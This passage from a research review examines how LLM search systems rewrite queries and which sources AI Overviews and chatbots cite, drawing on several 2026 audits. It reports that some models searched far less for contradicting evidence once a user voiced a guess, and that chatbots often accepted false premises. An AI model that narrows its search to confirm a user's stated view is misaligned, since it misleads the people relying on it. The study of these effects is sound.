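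*A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* (Bigdeli, Incesu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten query-rewriting methods under identical conditions. Some added keywords, some invented passages, and some searched with the original question first and used the top ten results to write the expanded query. The study used three kinds of search engine: a keyword engine, which matches words; a dense engine, which converts texts into lists of numbers and looks for the closest match in meaning; and a learned sparse engine, which matches words but automatically adds related ones. The main measure, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant results are near the top of the first ten.

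Rewriting a query helps most when the search engine cannot match related words without it. On one set of 43 web queries, the original wording scored 0.506 with the keyword engine. Added keywords from the method GenQR raised this to 0.548, and an invented passage from Query2Doc raised it to 0.687. With the dense engine, the original wording scored 0.702, added keywords made no difference, and the invented passage raised the score only slightly, to 0.728. With the learned sparse engine, both methods made the results worse.

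These scores measure relevance, so ten relevant pages that all take the same side can score perfectly. The study's closest test of viewpoints is ArguAna, a collection in which the task is to find the best counterargument to a given argument. Every language-model method raised the keyword engine's score on this task, from 0.300 to between 0.376 and 0.412, but slightly lowered the dense engine's, from 0.636 to between 0.616 and 0.626. A rewrite can therefore make opposing arguments harder to find.

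An invented answer could also introduce a slant the user never expressed. If the model writes that phone bans raise grades, the search will favor pages with the same claim. Methods that borrow from the top ten results carry a similar risk, since whatever those pages leave out is less likely to enter the new query.

### Retrieval bias

Dense search engines favor some pages for reasons unrelated to their content. Earlier research found that they prefer texts that are short, repeat the question's exact words, give the answer near the beginning, or mention the subject many times. A long, careful report can rank below a short page that repeats the subject's name. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewriting the query reduces these biases.

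They used 200 pairs of texts for each bias. Both texts in a pair contained the answer, but only one had the feature that engines tend to favor. For each of six engines, the researchers calculated the gap between the two texts' scores and summarized the gaps with a t-statistic:

t = average gap ÷ (standard deviation of the gaps ÷ √200)

A large t means the engine consistently favors the feature. Plain paraphrase cut the average t by 54 percent, from 8.72 to 4.02, and outperformed the methods that invent a passage.

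However, t can fall without any change in the average preference. For example, if the average gap is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.10, t is 7.1. If rewriting makes the scores noisier and doubles the standard deviation, t falls to 3.5, although the engine still favors the same texts by 0.05 on average. Goyal and colleagues concluded that paraphrasing lowered t largely by adding noise. When they measured how closely an engine's scores tracked each feature, they found that paraphrasing more than quadrupled sensitivity to the answer's position, doubled sensitivity to repetition, and reduced sensitivity to length by only 10 percent.

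The problem persisted in a harder test, which paired a text that had all four favored features but no answer with a text that contained the answer among unrelated material. On three engines, the original questions led to the right text in 0 to 2 percent of cases and paraphrased questions in 0 to 3.6 percent. Invented passages did better, reaching 20 percent on one engine, but still failed in most cases.

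Goyal and colleagues used small open models to write the queries, and commercial systems may do better. These biases are not political, but they affect source diversity by favoring publishers of short pages full of the expected words over publishers of long reports.

### A slanted question and three possible searches

Many people word their questions to fit what they already think. Suppose a parent types, "Why won't our school board ban phones when everyone knows they wreck kids' grades?" The system could keep the slant in its query, remove it or reverse it. For each option, the table gives an invented query and a made-up split of the ten pages that query finds. The last column gives the effective number of positions, where a page can be for a ban, mixed or against.

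| Query | Pages it would favor | For / mixed / against | Effective number of viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| "phones harm student grades evidence for school phone ban" (slant kept) | Campaigns for bans, teachers' accounts, news of schools where grades rose | 8 / 1 / 1 | 1.5 |
| "effect of school phone bans on grades" (slant removed) | Research reviews, government guidance, news reports on studies | 4 / 4 / 2 | 2.8 |
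| "school phone bans no improvement in grades criticism" (slant reversed) | Critiques of the studies, parents' objections, news of bans that changed little | 1 / 2 / 7 | 1.9 |

Each slanted query returns a less balanced set of pages than the neutral one, but a system that sent both slanted queries would collect nine pages for a ban, three mixed and eight against. The effective number would be 2.6, nearly as high as for the neutral query. A fan-out can produce a balanced set of sources even if no single query is balanced.

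Even the neutral query narrows the subject to grades, so pages on bullying, sleep or emergencies are unlikely to come up. It also leaves out the parent's literal question, which was why the board refuses. A search for "reasons school boards reject phone bans" would match that question closely and return mostly arguments against a ban. A faithful rewrite of a slanted question can therefore bring up the side the person disagrees with.

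### Whether rewriting changes the stance of the sources

No published study appears to have measured how often ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews or any other public product keeps, removes or reverses a question's slant when it writes its searches, or how this changes the stance of the pages it finds. Much of the concern about AI search and viewpoints depends on this rewriting. Researchers could test its effect by sending the user's own words and the system's queries to the same search engine on the same day, then classifying the returned pages by stance. Amani and colleagues had the prompts, queries and returned links, but did not search with the users' original words or classify pages by stance.

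The closest evidence comes from an artificial setting. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave models questions about fictional people and events, along with small document collections that supported a right and a wrong answer equally. At the end of some prompts, the user guessed the wrong person, said they were not sure and asked the model to check. The model then wrote its own queries for a simple keyword search engine.

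OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol found much less evidence against the guess. The share of trials in which they found at least one contradicting document fell by 55.5 percentage points for Luna and 41 for Sol, and their accuracy fell by 43.5 and 42 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 were essentially unaffected. Claude Haiku 4.5 still found the contradicting documents, but its accuracy fell by 15.2 points, so a balanced search does not guarantee a good answer.

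Luna tended to repeat the guessed name in its queries, and a keyword engine ranks documents containing that name higher. The model might have been looking for support for the guess or checking it as the user asked. Xiao and Yu could not separate the two, and a dense engine might react differently. Their questions also had one correct answer, unlike most political disputes. Still, the results show that an opinion in the prompt can limit what a system finds, to a degree that varies greatly between models. Luna and Sol found more contradicting evidence and became more accurate when instructed to search for evidence against their leading answer, but the same instruction made another company's model, MiniMax M2.5, less accurate.

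The order of search results also influenced the models. In a separate experiment, Xiao and Yu showed them the same three documents and swapped only the two that supported rival answers. Models adopted the wrong answer 7.6 to 66 percentage points more often when its document came first, with a clear effect in nine of ten models. Rewriting a question could therefore affect the answer by changing only the order of the pages the system finds.

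Commercial systems are also vulnerable to false information in questions. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six models with web search about events in the day's BBC news. Models that answered 88 to 96 percent of ordinary questions correctly got only 19 to 70 percent right when the questions contained a subtle false premise. The researchers measured only the answers, so the errors could have arisen in the search queries or at a later step.

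### The language and country of the sources

The evidence about the language of the queries is better. OpenAI says more than half of active ChatGPT users mainly use a language other than English. Peec AI's *ChatGPT searches in English, even when you don't* analyzed more than 10 million prompts and 20 million queries, and included only cases where the user's location matched the language, such as Polish prompts from Poland. For non-English prompts, 43 percent of ChatGPT's queries were in English. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Often Switches To English In Fan-Out Queries* reports that nearly 78 percent of runs with a non-English prompt included at least one English query. Peec AI put the share of such runs at 94 percent for Turkish and 66 percent for Spanish. The firm sells analysis of AI search, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but these are the only published figures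 on the language of rewritten queries in a public product. Amani and colleagues worked mainly with English conversations.

English queries can bring a Polish reader foreign research that a Polish search would miss, but they can also displace Polish newspapers. The reader may not know that the system searched in English.

Models can switch between languages when they search. In *CocoonBench*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 200 puzzles that required names found only in particular languages. One needed a church named in French and a person named in Serbian. The researchers recorded the language of every query. The best model averaged 69.7 percent accuracy. Models stuck to the language of the prompt or fell back on English in 5.8 percent of errors, switched to the wrong language in 22.2 percent, and searched in only some of the necessary languages in 37.8 percent. However, these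 puzzles gave models a reason to search in other languages, and an everyday question in Turkish may not indicate that Turkish sources would be better.

Records of cited sources are consistent with a bias toward English. Suzgun and colleagues found that models answering questions in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The models were 79 percent accurate in Hindi and 89 to 91 percent accurate in the other five languages. Most errors in all languages came from failing to retrieve the right source.

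A source in the user's language may come from another country. *Sources of Truth* (2026) examined the websites that AI systems cited for questions about mental health. National domains, such as .jp for Japan, received 38 percent of citations for Japanese and Spanish questions but 3.3 percent for Nepali and Twi, a language of Ghana. When the researchers also counted pages in the user's language on other domains, the share for Twi rose from 2.5 to 37.6 percent. Spanish speakers often received advice from the American health system, on US government pages written in Spanish.

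*Web search in Latin America* (2026) tested four language models with web search and several search engines, using English and local-language queries from the United States and from the country in the news. The language models used less local and less diverse news than the search engines. The query wording, the search engines the models used and the models' selection of sources could all have contributed. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) found that the language of a question affected which products an AI search interface recommended. The researchers considered retrieval the leading alternative explanation, but they could not check which pages the interface had found because it returned no citations.

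## Audits that compare cited sources with ranked results

Google and the chatbot companies don't show most of their rewritten searches, but anyone can see the links under an AI answer. In an audit, researchers send a set of queries to a system and compare the sources it cites with the ranked results for the same queries. Several teams have done this with thousands of queries, mostly on Google, and some of their findings contradict each other.

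### How often an AI answer appears

Google's AI Overviews can change which sources people see only when a search triggers one. Aral and colleagues measured how often this happens, using 11,372 English queries drawn at random from nine public collections of real searches. They ran the queries in autumn 2024 in the seven countries where Google then offered AI Overviews, and a year later in those countries and 236 others. They used SerpApi, a commercial service that retrieves Google's results pages automatically and can imitate a search from another country.

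By late 2025, AI Overviews had spread from 7 countries to 229. In the United States, the share of queries that triggered one rose from 42 to 67 percent. Most countries with AI Overviews had rates between 55 and 70 percent, but Iceland's was 7.4 percent, and France, Turkey, Iran, China and Cuba had none. Because the queries stayed the same, the rise must reflect Google's decisions, its technology or changes on the web.

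The share of queries that got an AI Overview rose most for Covid, from 1 percent in 2024 to 66 percent in 2025. Aral and colleagues call this a policy shift and connect it to an executive order on online speech that President Trump signed on the first day of his second term. They write that exposure jumped "almost overnight", but they took no measurements between November 2024 and August 2025, so they cannot say when in that period the change came. Google says it holds back AI Overviews on sensitive or rapidly evolving topics, and it may have stopped treating Covid as one. The Covid group was also small, with 74 queries. AI Overviews on Covid showed references only half of the time, compared with 92 percent for other topics.

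Xu and colleagues found a much lower figure, 13.7 percent, in spring 2026, but they used very different queries. Every day for 40 days, they collected trending searches in 19 categories from Google Trends, a public service that tracks the popularity of search terms. They ran 55,393 searches, each in a fresh browser with no history. Roughly half were about sports.

Other audits of Google found rates spread between these two, and some found rates outside that range. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's ranked results, its AI Overviews and its Gemini 2.5 Flash model with search switched on, using data from December 2025. Its benchmark of 11,500 queries took 5,000 from a collection of everyday searches and the rest from sources such as product searches, debate questions and requests for explanations on Reddit. *Characterizing Web Search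 in The Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Große Perdekamp and colleagues, 2026) used 4,706 queries about politics, science, shopping and general knowledge, sent in September 2025 to Google and five AI systems: AI Overviews, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two search-enabled versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Perplexity's Sonar.

In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared Google's ranked results, its AI Overviews, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with and without web search. They used 11,000 real Google searches from the public Natural Questions dataset, 1,000 on each of 11 topics. In *Information diversity and authority shifts in Google's AI overviews*, Sünkler, Lewandowski and colleagues (2026) audited 900 health queries on the US version of Google. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) sent 500 old Bing queries, in English and in Chinese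 translation, to Google and the Chinese search engine Baidu.

| Audit | Queries | Date | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grossman and colleagues | Trending topics | December 2025 | 8.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending searches | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |
| Grossman and colleagues | 5,000 everyday searches | December 2025 | 51.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | 11,000 searches, balanced by topic | Published 2026 | 57.8% |
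| Aral and colleagues | 11,372 searches, two thirds of them questions (US) | August–September 2025 | 67% |
| Kirsten and colleagues | 4,706 searches, mostly questions (US) | September 2025 | 81% |
| Sünkler and colleagues | 900 health searches | Published 2026 | 87.7% |
| Li and colleagues | 499 English searches, sent from Milan | June–July 2026 | 97.0% |

### Why the rates differ

Most of the spread comes from the kind of query. Xu and colleagues found an AI Overview for 64.7 percent of questions, which they defined as queries that start with a word like "how" or "is", and for 9.5 percent of everything else. Questions made up only 7.6 percent of their sample, so the overall rate is

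0.076 × 64.7 + 0.924 × 9.5 ≈ 13.7

About two thirds of Aral and colleagues' queries were questions. With that mix, Xu and colleagues' rate would have been

0.665 × 64.7 + 0.335 × 9.5 ≈ 46.2

The mix of questions alone would therefore account for more than half of the gap to Aral and colleagues' 67 percent, although the two teams defined questions a little differently.

Phrasing a search as a question has a modest effect on whether an AI Overview appears. Grossman and colleagues rewrote 1,000 questions as keywords, so that "when was the first cell phone call made" became "first cell phone call". AI Overviews appeared for 86.2 percent of the questions and 76.5 percent of the keyword versions. This gap of about 10 percentage points is much smaller than the 55 points Xu and colleagues found between questions and other trending searches. People who type questions usually want an explanation, while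 a fan who types the names of two football teams probably wants the score. Two-word searches made up 41 percent of Xu and colleagues' sample, and only 3.4 percent of them got an AI Overview.

Google also shows AI Overviews less often for new topics. Grossman and colleagues found them for 4.8 percent of queries that had begun trending in the past five days and 12.7 percent of older ones. Kirsten and colleagues found them for 3 of 100 trending searches. Google has good reason to be careful with new topics. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues asked who had won, and the AI Overview named Paul as the winner. Only one of the several sources it cited reported a win for Paul, and that was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

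The low rate of AI Overviews for new topics makes some comparisons between topics misleading. Xu and colleagues found AI Overviews for 7.5 percent of trending political searches and suggested that Google was using undisclosed editorial discretion. But Grossman and colleagues found them for 93.8 percent of queries in the form "What is the politician [name] known for?", and Kirsten and colleagues found them for 596 of 649 questions about recent executive orders. Google may limit AI Overviews on breaking political news, but it doesn't avoid politics in general.

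The share of Google searches that bring up an AI Overview has probably kept rising. Kirsten and colleagues included 1,000 queries from MS MARCO, a public collection of Bing searches, and AI Overviews appeared for 79 percent of them in the summer of 2025 and 85 percent that September. Li and colleagues sampled the same collection in mid-2026 and found AI Overviews for 97 percent, though they searched from Italy with a Google account. But Huang and colleagues found them for only 57.8 percent of searches from Natural Questions, a collection for which Grossman and colleagues found 86.2 percent. Part of the difference may be that Huang and colleagues weighted all topics equally, including those that bring up AI Overviews less often, such as sports (34 percent) and travel (32 percent).

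The 51.5 percent figure for everyday searches is probably the best estimate of how often Americans saw an AI Overview in late 2025. The rate is much higher for people who search in full sentences and much lower for people who mostly type the names of websites or teams.

### How many sources the lists share

Researchers usually compare lists of sources with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items on both lists divided by the number of different items on either. It runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. For two lists of n items that share s of them,

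J = s ÷ (2n − s)

Huang and colleagues listed the 100 domains that each system cited most over all 11,000 queries. The similarity between two lists is the number of domains they share divided by the number of different domains they name together. The lists for OpenAI's model with search and Google's ranked results had a similarity of 25 percent, with 40 shared domains out of 160. AI Overviews and ranked results had a similarity of 68 percent, or about 81 shared domains.

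Over thousands of questions, AI Overviews and ordinary Google results draw on much the same large sites, but for any single question they link to mostly different pages. Grossman and colleagues compared the pages shown for each query and found an average similarity of 0.18. Both lists had about nine links, so they typically shared fewer than three pages. Wikipedia, for example, can be among the top 100 sites for both even if Google ranks one of its articles for a question about volcanoes and the AI Overview cites another for a question about taxes.

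The audits agree closely on domains. Kirsten and colleagues found that 53 percent of the domains in an AI Overview were missing from the top ten ranked results for the same query, and 27 percent from the top 100. Xu and colleagues found that 52 percent were missing from the top ten. Sünkler and colleagues reported a source overlap of 46.2 percent for health queries, which is consistent with the other two audits.

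Xu and colleagues conclude that Google selects sources for AI Overviews by different criteria than it uses for its ranked results. Query fan-out is a simpler explanation. If Google rewrites a question into several queries and ranks pages for each in the usual way, many of the pages it finds would rank poorly for the user's own words. Kirsten and colleagues saw Gemini turn a question about the main goals of the Make America Healthy Again Commission into two searches, one with the word "goals" and one with "objectives". An outside audit records only the final links, so it cannot separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of different criteria.

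Part of the difference has nothing to do with AI, because search results also vary between runs and between search engines. Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice at the same moment. The similarity between the two runs was 0.78 for ranked results, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. They also compared Google's ranked results with other sources using a different measure, rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top of each list. Google's ranked results scored 0.14 against Bing's, 0.23 against Google's AI Overviews and 0.21 against Gemini. Switching from Google to Bing therefore changes the sources a person sees at least as much as switching from Google's links to its AI answers.

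The repeated runs also show how far AI search gives everyone the same sources. Two people who put the same question to Google at the same moment would share about seven of nine AI Overview sources. When Grossman and colleagues made trivial edits to their queries, such as replacing "what is" with "what's", the rank-biased overlap between AI Overview sources was 0.49, compared with 0.69 for unedited repeats. For ranked results, the overlap was 0.74 with edits and 0.86 without. Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries about two months later and found a similarity of 45 percent for ranked results and 18 percent for AI Overviews. A group of neighbors asking the same question would thus see a wider range of links in AI Overviews than in ranked results. They might still read much the same thing, since Kirsten and colleagues found that the topics the answers covered hardly changed.

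Li and colleagues found that only 179 of 5,341 sites appeared in Google's AI Overviews for both the English queries and their Chinese translations, a similarity of 0.034, although the answers were fairly close in meaning. This figure is not comparable with Huang and colleagues' 68 percent, because Li and colleagues counted every site, including the many that appeared once. They also counted English and Chinese Wikipedia as different sites.

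### Contradictory findings

The audits disagree about what kinds of sites gain from AI search.

| Subject | One result | A conflicting result |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Kirsten and colleagues: AI systems cite less popular sites than Google ranks. Grossman and colleagues agree. | Aral and colleagues: AI Overviews cite the most popular sites more often. |
| Credibility | Xu and colleagues: AI Overviews cite more credible sites. | Aral and colleagues: AI Overviews cite less credible sites. |
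| Social media and video | Xu and colleagues: AI Overviews cite these platforms far less. | Sünkler and colleagues: AI Overviews raise YouTube to the second-most-cited source on health. |

Different dates explain little of this, since Aral and colleagues, Kirsten and colleagues, and Grossman and colleagues all collected data between August and December 2025. They also used the same retrieval service and drew partly on the same collections of queries. They differ more in their popularity lists, their credibility ratings and, above all, the ranked results they chose for comparison.

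### Popularity

Kirsten and colleagues compared sources using Tranco, a ranking of websites by popularity. Of the sites in Google's ranked results, 38 percent were in Tranco's top 1,000 and 89 percent in its top million, compared with 34 and 85 percent of the sites cited in AI Overviews. Grossman and colleagues, also using Tranco, found a smaller gap in the top 1,000, which included 37.8 percent of ranked results and 36.5 percent of AI Overview sources. The gap was larger for the first source in each list, which was a top-1,000 site for 52.7 percent of queries in the ranked results and 40.0 percent in AI Overviews.

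Aral and colleagues measured popularity with a list from the network company Cisco that ranks domains by how often devices look up their addresses. They found that AI Overviews linked to the top 1,000 sites significantly more than ranked results did, and to less popular sites significantly less. But their supplement reports that 23.3 percent of the domains in AI Overviews were not in Cisco's top million, compared with 21.2 percent for ranked results. AI Overviews may have drawn more on both the most popular and the least popular sites, and less on those in between.

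Grossman and colleagues' results partly fit that reading. The sites that lost most in AI search ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 on Tranco, so they had a lot of traffic but were not necessarily household names. AI Overviews also cited more distinct sites from outside the top 100,000 than appeared in ranked results. The remaining disagreement is over the top 1,000 sites, where Aral and colleagues found a gain and the Tranco studies found a loss of 1 to 4 percentage points.

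Cisco's method could explain the disagreement. Its list counts lookups, including those made by phone apps contacting servers in the background, so it measures something other than readership. Geography could also explain it. Aral and colleagues averaged over 229 countries, while the other two teams based their main results on the United States. If Google's ranked results in Kenya include Kenyan newspapers while its AI Overviews there cite large American sites, the sites cited in AI Overviews will look more popular in a worldwide average. Nobody has tested either explanation, but anyone with Aral and colleagues' American results could score them with Tranco.

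The label "AI search" also covers very different products. Of the systems Kirsten and colleagues tested, the GPT-4o version that could choose whether to search was the least likely to cite a site in the top million. But the top-million sites it did cite had a median rank of 1,124, compared with 2,352 for ranked results and 5,647 for Perplexity's Sonar. It also searched so rarely that it averaged a quarter of a link per query. OpenAI has since replaced these models several times, so the figures are weak evidence about ChatGPT today.

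### Credibility

Xu and colleagues scored sites with PC1, an index that combines several expert and crowd ratings of news sites into one number between 0 and 1. Reuters scores 1.000, The New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. Sources in AI Overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the other links on the first page, and scored higher in all 19 categories.

Xu and colleagues recorded unusually long first pages, however. They collected 241,710 links for about 7,560 searches, or about 32 per page, while the other audits compared AI answers with about ten ranked results. Half of these links led to social media, video and forum platforms, which score low on PC1. Few people read that far down. When Xu and colleagues compared AI Overviews with only the first link, the ranked result was more credible (0.777 to 0.740). Ranked results also scored higher when they counted the first three links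 (0.753 to 0.736) and slightly higher with the first five (0.740 to 0.734). With the first ten, AI Overviews scored higher (0.730 to 0.696). The result therefore depends on how far down the page people are assumed to read.

Aral and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets for accuracy and political leaning, and found that AI Overviews cited fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones. The choice of rating system does not explain the conflict with Xu and colleagues, who repeated their whole-page comparison using the website's accuracy ratings and still found AI Overviews ahead. Which sites a rating system covers matters more. When Xu and colleagues included only sites that also had a score in another set of ratings, AI Overviews' lead on PC1 shrank from 0.122 to 0.008. A measure based on links between news sites showed no significant difference.

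Low coverage is also a serious problem in Aral and colleagues' audit. Media Bias/Fact Check rated only 20.8 percent of the domains in ranked results and 18.7 percent of those in AI Overviews. Many of the unrated sites are not news outlets. If a hospital was unrated, its page on sore knees could replace a tabloid's without raising the credibility score. Aral and colleagues also merged the medium and low ratings into one "low credibility" group, so a shift toward newspapers rated medium counts the same as a shift toward conspiracy websites.

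Grossman and colleagues used the same ratings for questions about members of Congress and their defeated opponents. Sites with medium or low credibility supplied 10.6 percent of the rated sources in ranked results, 11.4 percent in AI Overviews and 15.0 percent in Gemini's answers. Low-credibility sites made up less than 1 percent in all three. The audits suggest that the sources in AI Overviews are about as credible as Google's top few links, and perhaps slightly less so. There is better evidence that Gemini's sources are less credible, at least on politicians, where it relied more than Google's ranked results on the fan-written encyclopedia Fandom and the AI-written Grokipedia.

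The absence of well-known publishers may be part of the reason. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, including The New York Times, CNN, the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, that Gemini never cited, although Google's ranked results and AI Overviews each cited them for at least 20 queries. All 21 use a setting to deny Google permission to use their pages in Gemini. The setting is not supposed to affect AI Overviews, but AI Overviews also cited sites with this setting less often than ranked results did, which Grossman and colleagues could not explain.

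### Political leaning

Of these teams, only Aral and colleagues compared the political leaning of the sources. They found that AI Overviews cited significantly fewer left-leaning sites than ranked results did, and more right-leaning and centrist ones. The ratings they used cover only a fifth of domains. The "center" group combines sites that Media Bias/Fact Check considers least biased with those it labels pro-science, so an AI Overview that cites a science magazine instead of a liberal newspaper counts as more centrist.

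A small shift to the right brings the sources for a topic closer to balance if the ranked results lean left, but further from it if they already lean right. An average over all topics and countries cannot distinguish these cases. Such a shift can also occur without AI, since Bing and DuckDuckGo return right-leaning sources more often than Google does.

Many of the 21 publishers that Gemini never cited are American news organizations that Media Bias/Fact Check would probably place left of center. If AI Overviews underuse the same outlets, this would also make the Overviews' sources lean less to the left, even if Google had no political preference. This is a guess, because Aral and colleagues did not check which publishers had restricted Google's use of their pages.

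### Concentration and social media

Xu and colleagues found that citations in AI Overviews were less concentrated on a few large sites than first-page links were. The five most-cited sites in AI Overviews (YouTube, Wikipedia, Facebook, Instagram and USA Today) received 20.0 percent of citations, while the top five sites on the first page received 47.0 percent of links. The first page covered more sites, 15,383 against 7,466, but it also had about four times as many links. The published shares imply an effective number of sources between about 60 and 100 for AI Overviews and no more than about 22 for the first page. The gap might be smaller in a comparison with ten ranked results, because the long first page held so many links to a few social platforms.

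Baidu's sources are far more concentrated than Google's. Li and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.895 for the sites in Baidu's Chinese AI answers and 0.500 for those in Google's answers to the same queries. Although 443 sites appeared at least once in Baidu's answers, one supplied 27.1 percent of the sources, which alone keeps the effective number of sites below 14. The most frequent sites were Baidu's own encyclopedia, publishing platform and question-and-answer service. Li and colleagues counted these as separate sites, so the concentration by company is even greater. They searched from Milan, and users in China may see different answers.

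Grossman and colleagues found that Google's AI Overviews cited google.com and YouTube for a larger share of queries than its ranked results did, and most other large sites for a smaller share.

Studies disagree about social media mainly because they compare AI Overviews with different lists of results. Xu and colleagues found that social media, video and forum platforms supplied 14.2 percent of AI Overview citations and 49.9 percent of links on the long first page. Even for health, the figures were 10.7 and 26.7 percent. Sünkler and colleagues compared AI Overviews with only the ranked results, which favored clinical authorities, and found more user-made material in the AI Overviews. Both findings can be right if most social posts and videos on a Google page appear outside the ranked list, for example in separate rows of videos. Huang and colleagues, who also used about ten ranked results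 per query, found a gap in the same direction as Xu and colleagues, but a much smaller one. Social media and forums supplied 8.5 percent of AI Overview citations and 13.4 percent of ranked results. OpenAI's model took only 0.1 percent of its citations from these sources and 27.3 percent from encyclopedias and reference works, compared with about 10 percent from reference sources for both Google systems.

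The choice of AI product can matter more than the choice between AI and ranked links. A patient who asks about a side effect may get other patients' accounts from an AI Overview and almost none from an OpenAI model. An ordinary results page would show more of them than either. Personal accounts are less reliable than an encyclopedia on most medical facts, but they're often the only source on what a treatment feels like.

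### AI-written pages as sources

AI search cites some pages that were written by AI. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment, using the interfaces ordinary users see. They ran the text of each cited page through Pangram, an AI-writing detector, which classified about 16 percent of the distinct pages as AI-generated. All four systems cited such pages, which were most common in answers about the environment.

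Without a matching figure for ranked results, the 16 percent is not enough to tell whether AI search favors AI-written pages or just reflects a web full of them. Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026) came closer to an answer in *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, which studied Google's AI Overviews for "Your Money or Your Life" queries. Google uses that term for subjects such as health and finance, where bad information can do serious harm. AI Overviews cited AI-written pages more often than human-written ones at the same search rank. Most of the difference came from citations to pages outside the retrieved results.

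The cause is unclear. One possible cause is that dense search engines favor short pages that repeat the question. Language models can produce thousands of such pages, and companies that want AI systems to recommend them have a reason to do so. A preference for the style could then look like a preference for AI authorship. AI-text detectors also make mistakes, and they don't assess whether a text is true. Still, the finding supports the assumption in some knowledge-collapse arguments that search feeds AI output back into AI answers.

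### What audits cannot show

Most audits counted every source an AI Overview cited, including those not shown at first. When Grossman and colleagues collected their data, Google displayed three sources next to an AI Overview, and users had to click to see the rest. If an overview cited eight sites, a typical reader may never have seen five of them. Xu and colleagues clicked "Show more" on every AI Overview to reveal its full text, while Li and colleagues recorded only the references already visible.

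Each query also counts once in an audit, however many people typed it. Some queries in public collections are years old, and trending lists leave out private questions about health or marriage. The researchers also use clean browsers, with no history or connected Gmail account. Grossman and colleagues tested whether this matters by running 100 queries by hand from a signed-in browser. The sources differed from those in the automated runs no more than two automated runs differed from each other. This result is reassuring for AI Overviews in late 2025 but less so for AI Mode, which can draw on a person's email.

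Ratings of whole sites don't distinguish between pages on the same site, so a health agency's video and a supplement seller's video both count as YouTube. None of these audits sorted the cited pages by their position on a disputed question, so they measured the diversity of sources but not of viewpoints.

The main limitation of these audits is that they don't observe users. Robertson and colleagues traced the partisan gap in news reading mainly to people's own choices, which an audit of results pages could not have recorded. An AI Overview on school phone bans might cite a research review, a teachers' union and a parents' forum. An audit would record the same three sources whether a parent opened the forum thread, read only the first sentence of the answer and left, or trusted the answer more because it had three links beside it.

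## Analyses of what the answers say and leave out

An AI answer can cite a research review, a teachers' union and a parents' forum and still draw almost all of its content from the review. Citations alone do not show this, so several teams have analyzed the text of the answers, comparing it with the cited pages, with ranked results, or with answers to the same question at another time.

### How evenly answers use their sources

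Huang and colleagues measured source coverage, or how far a cited page supports the claims in an answer. They had a language model split each AI system's answers to 1,100 queries into single factual claims, about 16 per answer. They also downloaded the cited pages and cut the text into overlapping passages of about 100 words. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, estimated the probability that each passage supported each claim. For each claim, the researchers kept only the page's highest passage score. A page's coverage is the average of these scores over the answer's claims.

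Their Equal Coverage score shows how much coverage varies between the pages cited in one answer:

Equal Coverage = (|p₁ − p̄| + |p₂ − p̄| + … + |p_K − p̄|) ÷ K

where p₁ is the first page's coverage, p̄ is the average coverage of all the pages, and K is the number of pages. Suppose that an answer about school phone bans cites a research review with a coverage of 0.8, a union's page with 0.5 and a forum thread with 0.2. The average is 0.5, the three pages lie 0.3, 0 and 0.3 away from it, and the score is 0.6 ÷ 3 = 0.2. Despite the name, a higher score means less equal use of the sources, and 0 means perfectly even use.

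A cited page's coverage typically differed from the average for its answer by about 0.177 in Google's AI Overviews and 0.164 in OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with search. This small difference between the systems was no longer statistically significant when Huang and colleagues compared only the 338 queries for which both had usable answers. Average coverage was 0.45 for AI Overviews and 0.50 for OpenAI's model, and this gap remained in the matched queries. Huang and colleagues take the gap to mean that AI Overviews use each page less thoroughly. But AI Overviews in this sample cited about five pages per answer and OpenAI's model fewer than three, so each page may have supplied a smaller part of the answer.

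The method starts from the claims in the answer, so it is limited in what it can reveal about omissions. If the union's page has one paragraph of facts and nine on why bans fail, an answer that repeats the facts and omits the argument can still give the page high coverage. Equal Coverage also does not distinguish sources that repeat each other from sources that differ. An answer that cites three copies of one press release scores a perfect 0, and so does one that takes a separate third of its claims from each of three rival campaigns.

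### Which sources the answers favor

Huang and colleagues then checked whether certain kinds of page had more or less coverage than the other pages cited in the same answer. They repeated the analysis using Perplexity's search paired with a Grok model. The table shows the differences in percentage points.

| Type of cited page | OpenAI model with search | AI Overviews | Perplexity with Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
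| Wikipedia | +2.6 | +5.4 | +9.6 |
| Over 800 words | +3.9 | +4.6 | +5.0 |
| Under 200 words | −13.4 | −17.7 | −14.4 |
| Government | −4.2 | −3.5 | −4.6 |
| Social media and forums | No figure | −22.1 | No figure |
| Negative in tone | −3.7 (not significant) | −13.8 | −10.1 |
| First in the list of citations | +1.5 | +3.2 | +12.8 |

Wikipedia was the most-cited site in all of these systems, so its greater coverage adds to an existing advantage. AI Overviews also cite forums fairly often, but the answers match forum posts much less closely than they match other cited pages. A reader who sees a Reddit link under an AI Overview might assume that ordinary people's experiences shaped the answer, when they contributed little.

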